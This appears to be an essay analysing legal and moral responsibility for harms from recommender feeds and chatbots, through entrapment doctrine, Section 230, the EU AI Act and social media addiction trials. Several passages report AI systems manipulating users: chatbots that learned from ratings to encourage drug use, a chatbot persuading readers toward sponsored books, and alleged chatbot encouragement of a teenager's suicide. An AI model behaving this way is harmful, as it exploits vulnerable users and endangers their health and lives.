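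The company can be responsible for harming Owen if it knew that its system would harm some users, even though no engineer there chose the videos he saw or had ever heard of him. Similarly, a firework maker who knows that one rocket in a thousand explodes too early is responsible for the injuries this causes, despite being unable to predict whose hand will be injured.

In a note, Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. That standard is too high, since no manufacturer has such a guarantee for any product. In another note, he concedes that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers.

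Feed operators can also learn about a feed's effects after its release. Meta's survey of teenagers didn't settle whether Instagram had made them unhappy about their bodies, but it gave the company a reason to investigate and to try showing those who were unhappy fewer posts close to eating-disorder content. Once people at a company have such a warning, they can't blame the software for their decision to leave the feed unchanged.

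Losing control doesn't always remove responsibility. McKenna points out that a drunk driver may have no control over the car and still be responsible for driving, because she freely got drunk while planning to drive home. Similarly, a company that knowingly releases a system it can't control is responsible for releasing it. How much of the resulting harm it is responsible for depends on what it could have expected at the time.

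The last step of Matthias's argument also applies less well to feeds. He had in mind machines that explore planets or diagnose lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. A company that can't predict how its feed will affect people can show posts in chronological order instead, as X already did for some users.

Some of the gap remains. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, changing just the training method made a recommender shift its users' interests. The first engineer to cause such a shift this way might be blameless, but one who did it after reading about the experiment would have less of an excuse.

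### Are tools neutral?

An older view, that technology is neutral and only people have values, also supports the amplification claim. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends a careful version of this view. A gun can be used to murder or to protect, and nobody can point to the part of it that contains a value. Pitt thinks we should look at people's decisions to find out what went wrong.

Critics reply that a design can favour some outcomes whatever its users want. Langdon Winner's best-known example is a set of bridges near New York, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black people away from a beach. Historians have disputed the story, but a low bridge could keep every bus passenger away, including those who had never heard of Moses. Peter-Paul Verbeek adds that technologies change how people see their choices. For instance, once an ultrasound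 scan can reveal a serious condition before birth, expectant parents face a decision that earlier parents did not.

A recommender fits the critics' view better than a gun does. Engineers can point to the line of code that defines its score, and changing the score from comments to minutes watched could change which of a girl's interests the feed strengthens. Pitt could reply that the line only records what the company values. That may be the better description, but it doesn't give the company a defence, because Pitt's view attributes the feed's effects to the people who chose the score.

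### The case for leaving blame with users

Defenders of the amplification claim are right that most users keep a good deal of control. In the digital addiction experiment, most people who received a tool for limiting their own use chose to use it.

They can also warn that blaming a feed for harm excuses the person who did it. The reporter whose window Owen broke is unlikely to care much about what he watched, and if a year of angry videos excused wrongdoing, many people would be excused. This is a good reason to keep holding Owen responsible, but not to let the company off, since blaming the company need not reduce the blame on him.

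Their most worrying objection is about paternalism. If experts can declare a desire inauthentic, someone may feel entitled to overrule it. In the 1970s, some American parents hired "deprogrammers" to seize their adult children and talk them out of new religions. Metz notes that some scholars still regard many criticisms of cults as unfair attacks on unusual but sincere beliefs. Someone who is happy with an AI companion could complain of similar treatment. Since most wants are learned, as Friedrich Hayek said, a strict enough test of a desire's history could discredit almost any desire.

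Metz answers that the harm lies in how cult members acquire their beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. A group could teach only ordinary truths and still damage its members by training them not to think for themselves. On this view, a critic can object to a company's methods without telling users what to want. For example, a rule could require the company to explain why Owen sees each video and to let him turn the selection off, but he would still be free to dislike journalists.

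The answer works less well when the user's judgment is in doubt. Metz thinks that people who have fully unlearned their agency are not responsible for what they do, but he recognizes that saying so could reinforce their belief that they are incompetent. He suggests treating them the way parents treat children, by encouraging them to act responsibly before holding them fully accountable. This comparison is unlikely to reassure anyone worried about paternalism.

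However, Metz also says that the damage comes in degrees, and that someone may lose confidence in their judgment about money while keeping it about medicine. The Claude users who sent romantic messages they later disowned might have had a partial loss of this kind. They had handed over one sort of decision, without the isolation and fear that hold people in a cult. It would be absurd to treat them as generally incompetent, and most could presumably write their own messages again the next day.

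In some cases the company bears little or no responsibility. Suppose a woman discovers rock climbing through a feed, learns the risks, joins a club and breaks her ankle two years later. She knows how the feed works, could have stopped using it at any time, and is glad she found the sport. She has hardly any complaint against the company, even though its feed created her desire to climb rather than amplifying an existing one.

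## Legal rules that ask where a desire or a message began

Whether a feed created a desire or only strengthened it doesn't settle who is morally responsible for the harm, but some legal rules do depend on where a desire, message or decision came from. In US criminal law, the entrapment defence depends on where a person's readiness to commit a crime came from. A US statute's protection of websites from lawsuits depends on who produced a message, and an EU ban on manipulative AI depends partly on what caused a decision.

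### Where a criminal disposition came from

Entrapment is a defence for people whom the police or their informers induced to commit a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court established it in federal law in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932). During Prohibition, an undercover agent visited a North Carolina man named Sorrells and asked him for liquor. Sorrells said he had none. The agent, who had served in the same army division in the First World War, talked with him about the war and asked again. Sorrells then left, returned with half a gallon of whiskey and sold it to him for $5. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider entrapment and sentenced Sorrells to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, ruling that agents may offer an opportunity to commit a crime but may not "implant in the mind of an innocent person the disposition" to commit it.

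The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sherman v. United States* (1958) was less obviously innocent. He met a government informer at a doctor's office, where both were apparently getting treatment for drug addiction. The informer said his treatment wasn't working and asked Sherman to find him drugs. Sherman first refused, then avoided the subject, and finally gave in after repeated requests. He also went back to using drugs. The Court found entrapment even though Sherman had old convictions for selling and possessing narcotics.

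Sherman presumably still had some craving for drugs, so a company in the informer's position could say that it had only amplified that craving. This argument would not have helped the prosecution, which had to show that Sherman was ready to *sell* drugs when the informer approached him. A craving he was trying to overcome didn't show this.

The most detailed treatment of origin is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). In February 1984 Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines from a California bookshop. They contained photographs of naked boys, some of them preteens, which it was then legal to receive. He testified that he had expected pictures of men aged 18 or older. Within three months, Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children through the post, and postal inspectors found Jacobson's name on the bookshop's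 mailing list. Two government agencies then spent more than two years writing to him through five invented organizations and an invented pen pal:

- In January 1985, a fake society that opposed "outdated puritan morality" sent him a membership form and a questionnaire. He joined, and his answers showed some interest in sexual material about preteens, although he wrote that he opposed paedophilia.
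- In May 1986, a fake research company wrote to him, and he asked for more information. A fake lobbying group then told him that it was campaigning for sexual freedom and would pay for this by selling items from a catalogue.
- An inspector wrote to him as "Carl Long", using a tactic called mirroring, which meant reflecting whatever interests the other person expressed. Jacobson replied that he liked men in their late teens and early twenties. He wrote two letters and then stopped.
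- In the spring of 1987, the Customs Service sent him a brochure for child pornography, and he placed an order that nobody filled. The Postal Service, posing as a foreign trading company, wrote that the concern about such material was "hysterical nonsense" and complained of censorship. It then sent a catalogue, from which he ordered a magazine. Agents delivered a copy and arrested him.

When investigators searched Jacobson's house, they found the two magazines from 1984 and the government's mailings, but nothing else to suggest an interest in child pornography. Jacobson said he had wanted to see what the fuss was about.

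A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. The majority agreed that he was predisposed to break the law by May 1987. But the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this predisposition was "independent and not the product of the attention" he had received from the government, and it had not. The 1984 order showed only a "generic inclination" towards a range of conduct, much of it legal.

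This is a legal answer to the redescription problem. The prosecution described Jacobson's desire so broadly that it predated the first letter, but the majority insisted on a description narrow enough to fit the crime. If judges applied the same reasoning to a company that had mirrored a user's interests for two years, the company could not rely on the fact that the user had some related interest at the start.

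Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, pointing out that Jacobson had two chances to buy illegal material and took both. Nobody had threatened him or played on his sympathy, and he could have thrown the letters away. O'Connor feared that every defendant would now blame the sales pitch. A drug buyer could claim that the seller's description of the drug had created the urge to try it. Critics of recommender systems face the same difficulty, because if an attractive description is enough to create a desire, almost any advertisement creates one. The majority relied on the length and political content of the government's campaign, but gave no rule for how much persuasion is too much.

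### What the defendant would have done otherwise

The majority in *Jacobson* also described entrapment as catching a law-abiding person who, "if left to his own devices", would probably never have broken the law. This is close to the removal test, and the Seventh Circuit gave that description weight in *United States of America v. Hollingsworth* (1994). Pickard, an orthodontist, and Hollingsworth, a farmer, had set up an international finance business that attracted no customers. When Pickard advertised one of its foreign banking licences for sale, only an undercover customs agent answered. The agent eventually got the two men to launder $200,000.

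Pickard and Hollingsworth were willing to commit the crime, but Judge Richard Posner's majority held that predisposition also requires being in a position to commit it. The defendant's training, job or contacts must make it likely that "some criminal" would have drawn him in if the government hadn't. Posner imagined agents who ask a man whether he would like to be a counterfeiter, then buy him a printer, hire his staff and leave him only a button to press. The man agrees at once, but he would never have counterfeited anything without them. No real criminal would have hired Pickard and Hollingsworth either, so the court acquitted both. McAdams (2007), in *Reforming Entrapment Doctrine in United States v Hollingsworth*, welcomed this reading as more rational but noted that the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had rejected it.

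On Posner's view, the entrapment defence fails if somebody else would probably have recruited the defendant, because the agents are then entitled to catch him first. This argument doesn't help two betting companies that each say the other would have hooked the same boy. It depends on the purpose of a sting, which is to catch people who would commit crimes anyway. A betting company serves no such purpose when it gives a boy a craving, even if its rival would have done the same.

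### Looking at the police instead

In *Sherman*, Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but thought judges should stop asking where the intention to commit the crime came from. He pointed out that in every sting, the police want the particular crime to happen. He would have asked whether police methods were likely to draw in only people ready to commit such crimes, or also people who would normally resist. He argued that if agents approach two suspects in the same way, one shouldn't go to prison merely because he has a criminal record. His test would also stop prosecutors from bringing up that record, which may prejudice a jury.

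The majority's test requires evidence about one person's mind before the first contact. For a user of a feed or chatbot, old messages, purchases and searches might provide that evidence. Experiments can't, because they measure averages. In the 28-day trial of ChatGPT, 43.2% of people preferred AI after personal conversations, which accounted for about 13 of those percentage points. So the conversations caused the preference in at least 30% of the people who had it, but nobody can tell which people those were.

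Frankfurter's test suits experiments much better. A researcher can randomly assign people to a system and check how often it changes those who showed no interest beforehand. If it changes many of them, the system is dangerous regardless of what any particular user was like.

### Why entrapment is only a partial analogy

Someone who commits a crime because a company's software encouraged it can't plead entrapment. The Seventh Circuit said in *Hollingsworth*, "There is no defense of private entrapment." McAdams explains that this is true no matter how reluctant the defendant was, unless the pressure amounted to duress. Owen, who smashed a reporter's window after watching angry videos for a year, would have no defence even if he could prove that the feed had created his hatred.

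Frankfurter reasoned that temptation doesn't make an act less criminal, whoever the tempter is, but that courts should not help a government punish crimes it manufactured. The entrapment defence therefore restrains the state more than it excuses the defendant, and it imposes no liability on the tempter.

The burden of proof also falls on different parties. Prosecutors had to show that Jacobson's disposition was independent of their letters. In an ordinary lawsuit, the parents of an ill teenager would have to show that the feed caused the harm, so the company wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

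### Who produced the message

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is usually an obstacle to lawsuits over harmful posts in the United States. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Congress passed it after a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's libel, partly because Prodigy deleted some other messages. Under that ruling, a service that ignored every post would have been safer from liability. Section 230 lets companies remove posts without becoming liable for those they leave up.

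The protection covers only other people's content. A company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing a message can still be sued over it. The Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008) set out an influential test for when a company is responsible in this way. Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who needed one. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose from menus the kinds of people they would live with. It then hid listings from users who didn't fit. Two fair housing groups sued it for discrimination.

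The judges held that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes "materially" to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had no immunity for writing the questions, requiring answers and using them to filter listings. It kept its immunity for what users wrote in an open comment box, even though some said they wanted only white housemates, because the site had not encouraged such remarks. A company that merely provides "neutral tools" keeps its immunity even if people use them unlawfully. An editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message also keeps it, but an editor who deletes the "not" from a statement that somebody did not steal a painting loses it.

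Some Roommates.com users surely wanted to avoid gay housemates before they joined. Their existing preference didn't protect the company, because the test is where the message began, not where the desire behind it began. Three dissenting judges objected that sorting and searching are exactly what Congress meant to protect.

### Are recommendations the company's own speech?

A recommender doesn't write the videos it shows, but a company decides how it will select them. Courts disagree about which fact matters more.

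In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the mother of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson sued TikTok after her daughter died trying a "Blackout Challenge", in which people film themselves being choked until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on Nylah's feed. A lower court dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived it. Shortly before that ruling, the Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform that curates other people's posts creates its own expressive product, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the selection is the company's own speech, it can't also be information provided by somebody else, which is what Section 230 covers.

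The judges limited their ruling to recommendations that Nylah had not asked for. If she had found the video by searching, TikTok might have been more like a library. They also noted that the Supreme Court had not addressed algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". TikTok accepted that the complaint described a different kind of algorithm, which also used facts such as a user's age.

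A company that says its feed only mirrors its users might try to use that exception. If it succeeded, it could argue that the recommendations were not its own speech and that Section 230 still applied. But its claim to First Amendment protection would then be weaker, because that protection depends on the company having expressed something.

The Third Circuit's reasoning is open to doubt. An anthology's editor expresses something by choosing the poems, but other people still wrote them. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agreed that Section 230 should not block a claim about TikTok's own design, but criticized the judges' reasoning.

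Other courts have ruled the opposite way. The Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) arose from the murder of nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. A daughter of the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, one of the victims, argued that Facebook's design had helped to radicalize the killer. As Walker (2026) points out, Facebook had designed and deployed the algorithm that allegedly directed the killer to white supremacist material. The court still dismissed the claims because they challenged how the algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content", as Judge Barbara Keenan put it (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child*, 2025). According to a brief by Meta (2025), the court also held that the complaint failed under South Carolina law.

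In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), families of victims of the 2022 racist mass shooting in Buffalo argued that social media had addicted and radicalized the killer. A lower court let their claims proceed, but the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reversed by three votes to two. It held that recommendation algorithms "do not deprive those defendants of their status as publishers" (quoted in New York Appellate Digest, 2025). *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, reports that the majority relied on the First Amendment as well as Section 230. So the majority saw no contradiction in protecting the selection of posts as the company's expression while treating the posts themselves as somebody else's.

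The Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict. TikTok dropped its appeal in *Anderson*, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, and the Court declined to hear *M.P.* in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). Families' chances therefore depend on where they sue. A claim about recommendations that can go ahead in Pennsylvania, which is in the Third Circuit, would fail in South Carolina, which is in the Fourth.

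None of these courts decided whether a feed had changed what anyone wanted. They were deciding whether the claims could proceed, so they had to assume that the families' factual allegations were true. Even an experiment proving that Facebook's algorithm creates racial hatred would not have saved the claim in *M.P.* from Section 230. In the Third Circuit case, such evidence could matter later, when the family has to prove that the recommendation caused the harm.

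### When the company's software writes the words

A chatbot composes its replies, so the company's position is weaker. The company can argue that the model learned from other people's writing and was responding to the user's prompt. But Section 230 doesn't protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating a message, and in *Roommates.com* the judges treated a profile produced jointly by the site and its user as partly the site's own. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-written text would fall outside the protection. His remark fits the wording of the statute but was not a ruling. The company has a better argument for immunity when its chatbot only quotes a web page.

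Chat logs usually show who wrote a sentence, so the origin of a message is much easier to prove than the origin of a desire. A company may be immune if its feed gives a girl an entirely new wish to starve herself using only other people's videos. It probably isn't immune if its chatbot encourages a wish she already had, because the chatbot wrote the encouragement. This can seem backwards, but it means that Section 230 gives no general protection to companies that only amplify desires. A company without that protection isn't automatically liable, because the family still has to prove its case.

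### What caused the decision

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including two that concern influence. The bans took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, a company that breaks them has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Point (a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must cause them to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

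This is a removal test for decisions, so it doesn't require a new desire. A deceptive chatbot that amplifies a girl's existing wish to be thin until she stops eating has caused a new decision. If she would have stopped eating anyway, point (a) does not apply.

In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interpreted the ban as covering systems that pick up manipulative techniques during training, even though the word "purposefully" seems to exempt a company whose system learned to manipulate people by accident. On that reading, the ban would cover the chatbots that learned from simulated users' ratings to encourage drug use. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the last word on what the Act means.

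Point (b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if it materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't contain the phrase about decisions a person would not otherwise have taken, so a system that feeds a 14-year-old's existing wish to diet could break it. The Commission's examples include a game that uses AI to give children unpredictable rewards so that they play compulsively. Point (b) covers only the listed vulnerabilities, and a chatbot that singled out gullible adults would not obviously be exploiting any of them. Regulators also still need some idea of what a person's behaviour would otherwise have been before they can call it distorted.

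Experiments can supply more of the evidence here than in entrapment cases, because a regulator judges a system and doesn't have to explain one person's history. In the e-book experiment, telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, to 61.2%. So at least 56% of those who chose one would not have done so without that instruction, which means the chatbot probably changed the choice of any one of them picked at random.

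But the worst possible outcome was that someone got the wrong novel. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, which is more clearly deceptive, the increase was only about 14 people in 100. Researchers can't ethically expose people to a chatbot likely to cause them serious harm, and the experiments in which chatbots did give dangerous advice used simulated patients and addicts. A regulator would have to combine such results with a company's records and with reports of actual injuries.

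### Encouraging other people's wrongs

Two further US rules concern companies whose users harm somebody else. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the resulting infringement. Grokster's users already wanted free music, but the Court focused on evidence of the company's purpose, including its efforts to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy.

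In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of aiding the group. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It reasoned that their recommenders matched all kinds of content with users who might like it, and that knowing terrorists were among those users did not amount to deliberately helping with the attack.

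Under both rules, a plaintiff does not have to show that the company created anyone's desire, and showing it would not be enough to win. Internal emails and marketing plans are better evidence of purpose than a randomized trial, which can measure a system's effects on people but not its owners' aims. Neither rule helps a teenager who stops eating, because both require that the person influenced wronged someone else.

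## Negligence and product liability, where worsening can be enough

In the United States, a teenager harmed by a feed or a chatbot can sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. She may also have a claim under product liability law, which covers goods with a dangerous design or inadequate warnings. In either case, she has to show that the company's conduct caused her harm. She doesn't have to show that the company created the underlying desire or illness, because making an existing condition worse is also harm.

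### What counts as a cause

A Los Angeles jury decided the first social media addiction case to go to trial, so California's jury instructions are a useful example. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning one "that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm". The factor can't be remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. The word "substantial" is a little misleading, because the state's Supreme Court has said that even "a very minor force" counts if it does cause harm.

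California's older jury instruction on causation used the phrase "proximate cause". In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned, the jury found the defendants negligent but decided that their negligence was not a proximate cause of his death. The state's Supreme Court rejected the instruction because it could lead jurors to consider only the cause closest to the harm. When an app harms someone, the closest cause is usually the user's own choice, so jurors given that instruction could overlook the app's role.

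The substantial factor test still includes a removal test, under which conduct doesn't count as a cause if the same harm would have occurred without it. An exception applies to independent causes that operate at the same time and would each have been enough to produce the harm. If a boy uses two betting apps and either would have given him the same craving, neither company can use the other's app to deny that its own was a cause. The exception fits less well if he used one app and would have switched to the other without the first, because the second app was not yet affecting him.

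Other instructions deal with people who already had problems:

- Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor is still responsible when another person, event or condition contributed substantially too.
- The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3927. Aggravation of Preexisting Condition or Disability* (2025) rules out damages for a condition the plaintiff already had, but requires compensation for making it worse.
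- The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025) requires full compensation for the harm the defendant caused, even if a healthy person would not have suffered it. As one court put it, a wrongdoer takes the victim "as he finds him".

Suppose a girl has a mild eating disorder when she joins an app, and the disorder is severe a year later. A jury finds the app's design negligent. It values her suffering and treatment over the year at $300,000, and decides that they would have come to $100,000 without the app. The company owes her the difference, $200,000. It owes her that amount even if the same use would have caused a healthy girl only $10,000 of harm. It would owe nothing if her disorder would have become just as severe without the app.

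A girl who sues has to prove that the app more likely than not caused her harm. Suppose an experiment shows that an app raises the share of girls with an eating disorder from 4 in 100 to 7 in 100. At least three of the seven, or 43%, would have been well without it. On its own, this doesn't show that any particular girl's disorder probably came from the app. But the app may also have made the other four more ill, and they can claim for that, though they would get nothing if courts compensated people only for illnesses that a product had created.

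### Kaley's case against Instagram and YouTube

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case was a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley. She testified that she began using social media as young as six, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled before trial for undisclosed sums.

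Her lawyers concentrated on design features, partly because Section 230 protects companies from claims about other people's posts. These features included *infinite scroll*, a feed that never ends, and *autoplay*, which starts the next video automatically. In his opening statement, her lawyer Mark Lanier compared the phone to a slot machine, with the swipe of a finger as the handle and mental stimulation as the prize (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026).

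Meta had tried to end the case before trial, arguing in part that Kaley used Instagram because she liked the content there. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl replied that Kaley's reason for starting might be relevant, but there was also evidence that features affecting her *continued* use had contributed to her injury. Kaley's initial desire therefore didn't settle who was responsible for what happened afterwards, and Kuhl left that question to the jury.

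At the trial, Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt came close to stating the removal test. Claims Journal (2026) quotes him asking whether Kaley's life would be "completely different" without Instagram, or whether she would "still be struggling with the same things". Those alternatives leave out the legally important possibility that she would have had the same problems in a milder form.

The defence had plenty of evidence of other causes. According to KEYT, Kaley was three when her mother divorced her father, who was abusive, and she had told therapists about verbal abuse from her parents, bullying and worries about her body. An expert's data showed that 71% of her interactions on the four platforms were on TikTok, 15% on Snapchat, 12% on Instagram and 2% on YouTube. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History* (2026) reports that Google's lawyers said she had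 averaged about half an hour a day on YouTube in recent years, which they considered too little for an addiction.

Both sets of figures have weaknesses. The expert counted likes, comments and shared posts, and people can watch for hours without doing any of these. YouTube had no data on Kaley from before 2020, because she had deleted her account history, so her recent average is weak evidence of how much she used it as a child.

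Kaley testified that she had not had the negative feelings associated with her *body dysmorphia*, a disorder in which people fixate on flaws in their appearance, before she used social media and its filters (Fortune (2026)). She also said that social media had worsened her existing mental health problems. The case therefore involved claims of both new and worsened illness, and the jury did not have to separate them.

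### What the jury decided

Kuhl told jurors that another cause of Kaley's harm would not excuse a defendant. Clay Calvert, a critic of the verdict, reports in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (2026) that she also told them they couldn't hold a company liable for allowing or "recommending any third-party content". So the jury could not have held a company liable for the videos its recommender chose, even if those videos had selectively amplified one of Kaley's desires. The jury could consider only how the platforms' own features had affected her.

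The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) put seven questions to the jury about Meta. In shortened form, they were:

1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was its negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Should Meta have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Should it have known that users would not realize this?
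5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company have warned users or told them how to use the platform safely?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury answered yes to all of these and to matching questions about YouTube. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with Kaley on every question, according to Good Morning America. California requires nine for a civil verdict.

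None of the seven questions was about whether Kaley was addicted or whether Instagram had created her wish to use it. A juror could have believed that her troubles began at home and still answered yes to all seven.

The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and, after finding that both companies had acted with malice, another $3 million to punish them. According to Daily Journal, the jury assigned 70% of each sum to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta owed $4.2 million in total and YouTube $1.8 million.

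On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), from Kaley's law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes Kuhl as finding enough evidence that Instagram's design features "were a substantial factor" in the harm. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. YouTube followed on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury's answers are findings of fact, unlike the claims in a complaint, but a higher court could still overturn the verdict on legal grounds.

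### How strong are the companies' objections?

**Causation.** Meta's public position is that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Calvert quotes a Wall Street Journal editorial making a similar point, that most children who use social media don't develop severe problems and that Kaley had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child. Neither fact rules out Instagram as a cause. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. Abuse may have made Kaley more vulnerable, but a careless company is liable for all the harm it causes her, even if a less vulnerable child would have suffered less.

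A better objection is that nobody could observe Kaley growing up without Instagram. Jurors had to rely on her memory, her medical records and experts who disagreed. The large experiments on feeds don't help much, because they followed adults for a few months, while Kaley had used these apps since childhood. I think this leaves real doubt about how much of her illness the apps caused, although the jury only had to find that they had more likely than not contributed to it.

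YouTube argued on free-speech grounds that Kaley's claims about likes, notifications and curated feeds "directly targeted speech". Meta told the judge that Kaley was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Judge Kuhl answered that features such as endless scrolling affect how people use a platform whatever content they see.

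Meta has a point, since nobody would scroll for hours through blank screens. Nobody would keep playing a slot machine that never paid out either, but we can still ask whether a slot machine's lever makes gambling harder to stop. Researchers could test Kuhl's distinction by showing two groups the same posts, one with infinite scroll and one with pages that end. If the first group found it much harder to stop, the design would be having an effect beyond that of the content.

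**User choice.** YouTube's lawyer pointed out that Kaley could have turned off autoplay, likes and comments but hadn't. Calvert also quotes the columnist George Will, who thinks such lawsuits treat people as too weak to be accountable for their actions, and the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who points out that novels and television series also use cliffhangers to keep their audiences.

Will's complaint is much weaker when the user is six years old. It has more force for adults, and in a California negligence case a jury can reduce an adult's damages in proportion to their own carelessness. Chemerinsky's comparison is harder to answer. Negligence law allows a company to hold people's attention, but not if it should have foreseen serious harm and could reasonably have prevented it. That test probably protects novelists, but it gives app designers only a rough idea of what they may do.

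### Settlements after the verdict

State governments also sued Meta. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million after finding that its platforms harmed children's mental health and safety. A judge later added $567 million for measures to protect young users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

In August 2026, a group of states took Meta to trial in federal court. Schmidt told the jury that Meta had spoken for years about people "struggling with social media" and had made meaningful efforts to help them (Michigan Public (2026)). The same month, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and US territory and promised to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media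 Caused Depression* (2026).

The second individual trial in Los Angeles ended before it had properly begun. The plaintiffs were S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. Both said they started watching YouTube as early as age three and using the other platforms at about nine. They said features such as autoplay and infinite scroll caused compulsive habits that led to depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

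TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both S.J. and K.D.B. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with both on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026), so no jury heard the evidence.

A settlement doesn't establish that a company caused the alleged harm. Companies settle for many reasons, including legal costs, embarrassing documents, and the size of the risk. If 1,000 of the thousands of pending cases ended like Kaley's, the damages would total $6 billion.

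### Lawsuits over chatbots

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent case of this kind. Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot that played a fictional character. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

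The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT, which their son first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death. In its reply that November, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT by breaking rules on use by minors and getting around its safeguards. It also said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used it.

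The last of these points resembles Meta's defence against Kaley, but it could matter more in a case about a death. When a plaintiff survives, a jury can award damages for the part of her illness that the company caused. According to the notes to California's aggravation instruction, that instruction isn't proper in a wrongful death case, where the family seeks compensation for its own loss. If jurors decide a boy would have died at the same time without the chatbot, his family can't recover damages for his death, but if they decide he would have lived, his earlier illness doesn't excuse the company.

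The misuse argument depends on what OpenAI could foresee. A ladder maker isn't usually liable if someone uses a ladder as a bridge between two roofs. But teenagers routinely ignore age rules, and a company that knows this may have to design its product with them in mind.

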